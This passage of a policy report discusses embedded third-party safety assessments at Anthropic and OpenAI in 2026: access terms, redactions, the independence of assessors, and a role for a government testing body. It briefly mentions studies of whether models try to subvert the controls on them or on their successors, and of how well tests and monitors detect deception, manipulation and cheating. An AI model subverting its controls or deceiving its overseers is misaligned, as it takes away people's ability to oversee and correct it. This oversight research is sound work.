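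Anthropic had wider rights over the study METR published in November, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions.

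OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
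- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

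The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and to redact confidential information. For Apollo, the redactions can include the evidence behind a conclusion, though OpenAI may not request one just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the scheme, but concludes that it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

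Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to the messages matters because assessors who see only what they ask for will miss problems they haven't thought to ask about.

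Private evaluators have their own problems with independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR lacks the regulatory powers that back those examiners. Companies can also try to buy a private evaluator, which they cannot do with a public body, although they can hire its staff. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

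METR now works inside two frontier laboratories, so AISI can no longer count on having a better view across developers. Public bodies could still usefully read evidence that is withheld from the public, which METR cannot do. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to withhold evidence from competitors, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a government testing team that trains no frontier models and already handles secrets. If the companies agreed, or a law required it, AISI could check the unredacted evidence and tell ministers whether it supports the published conclusions.
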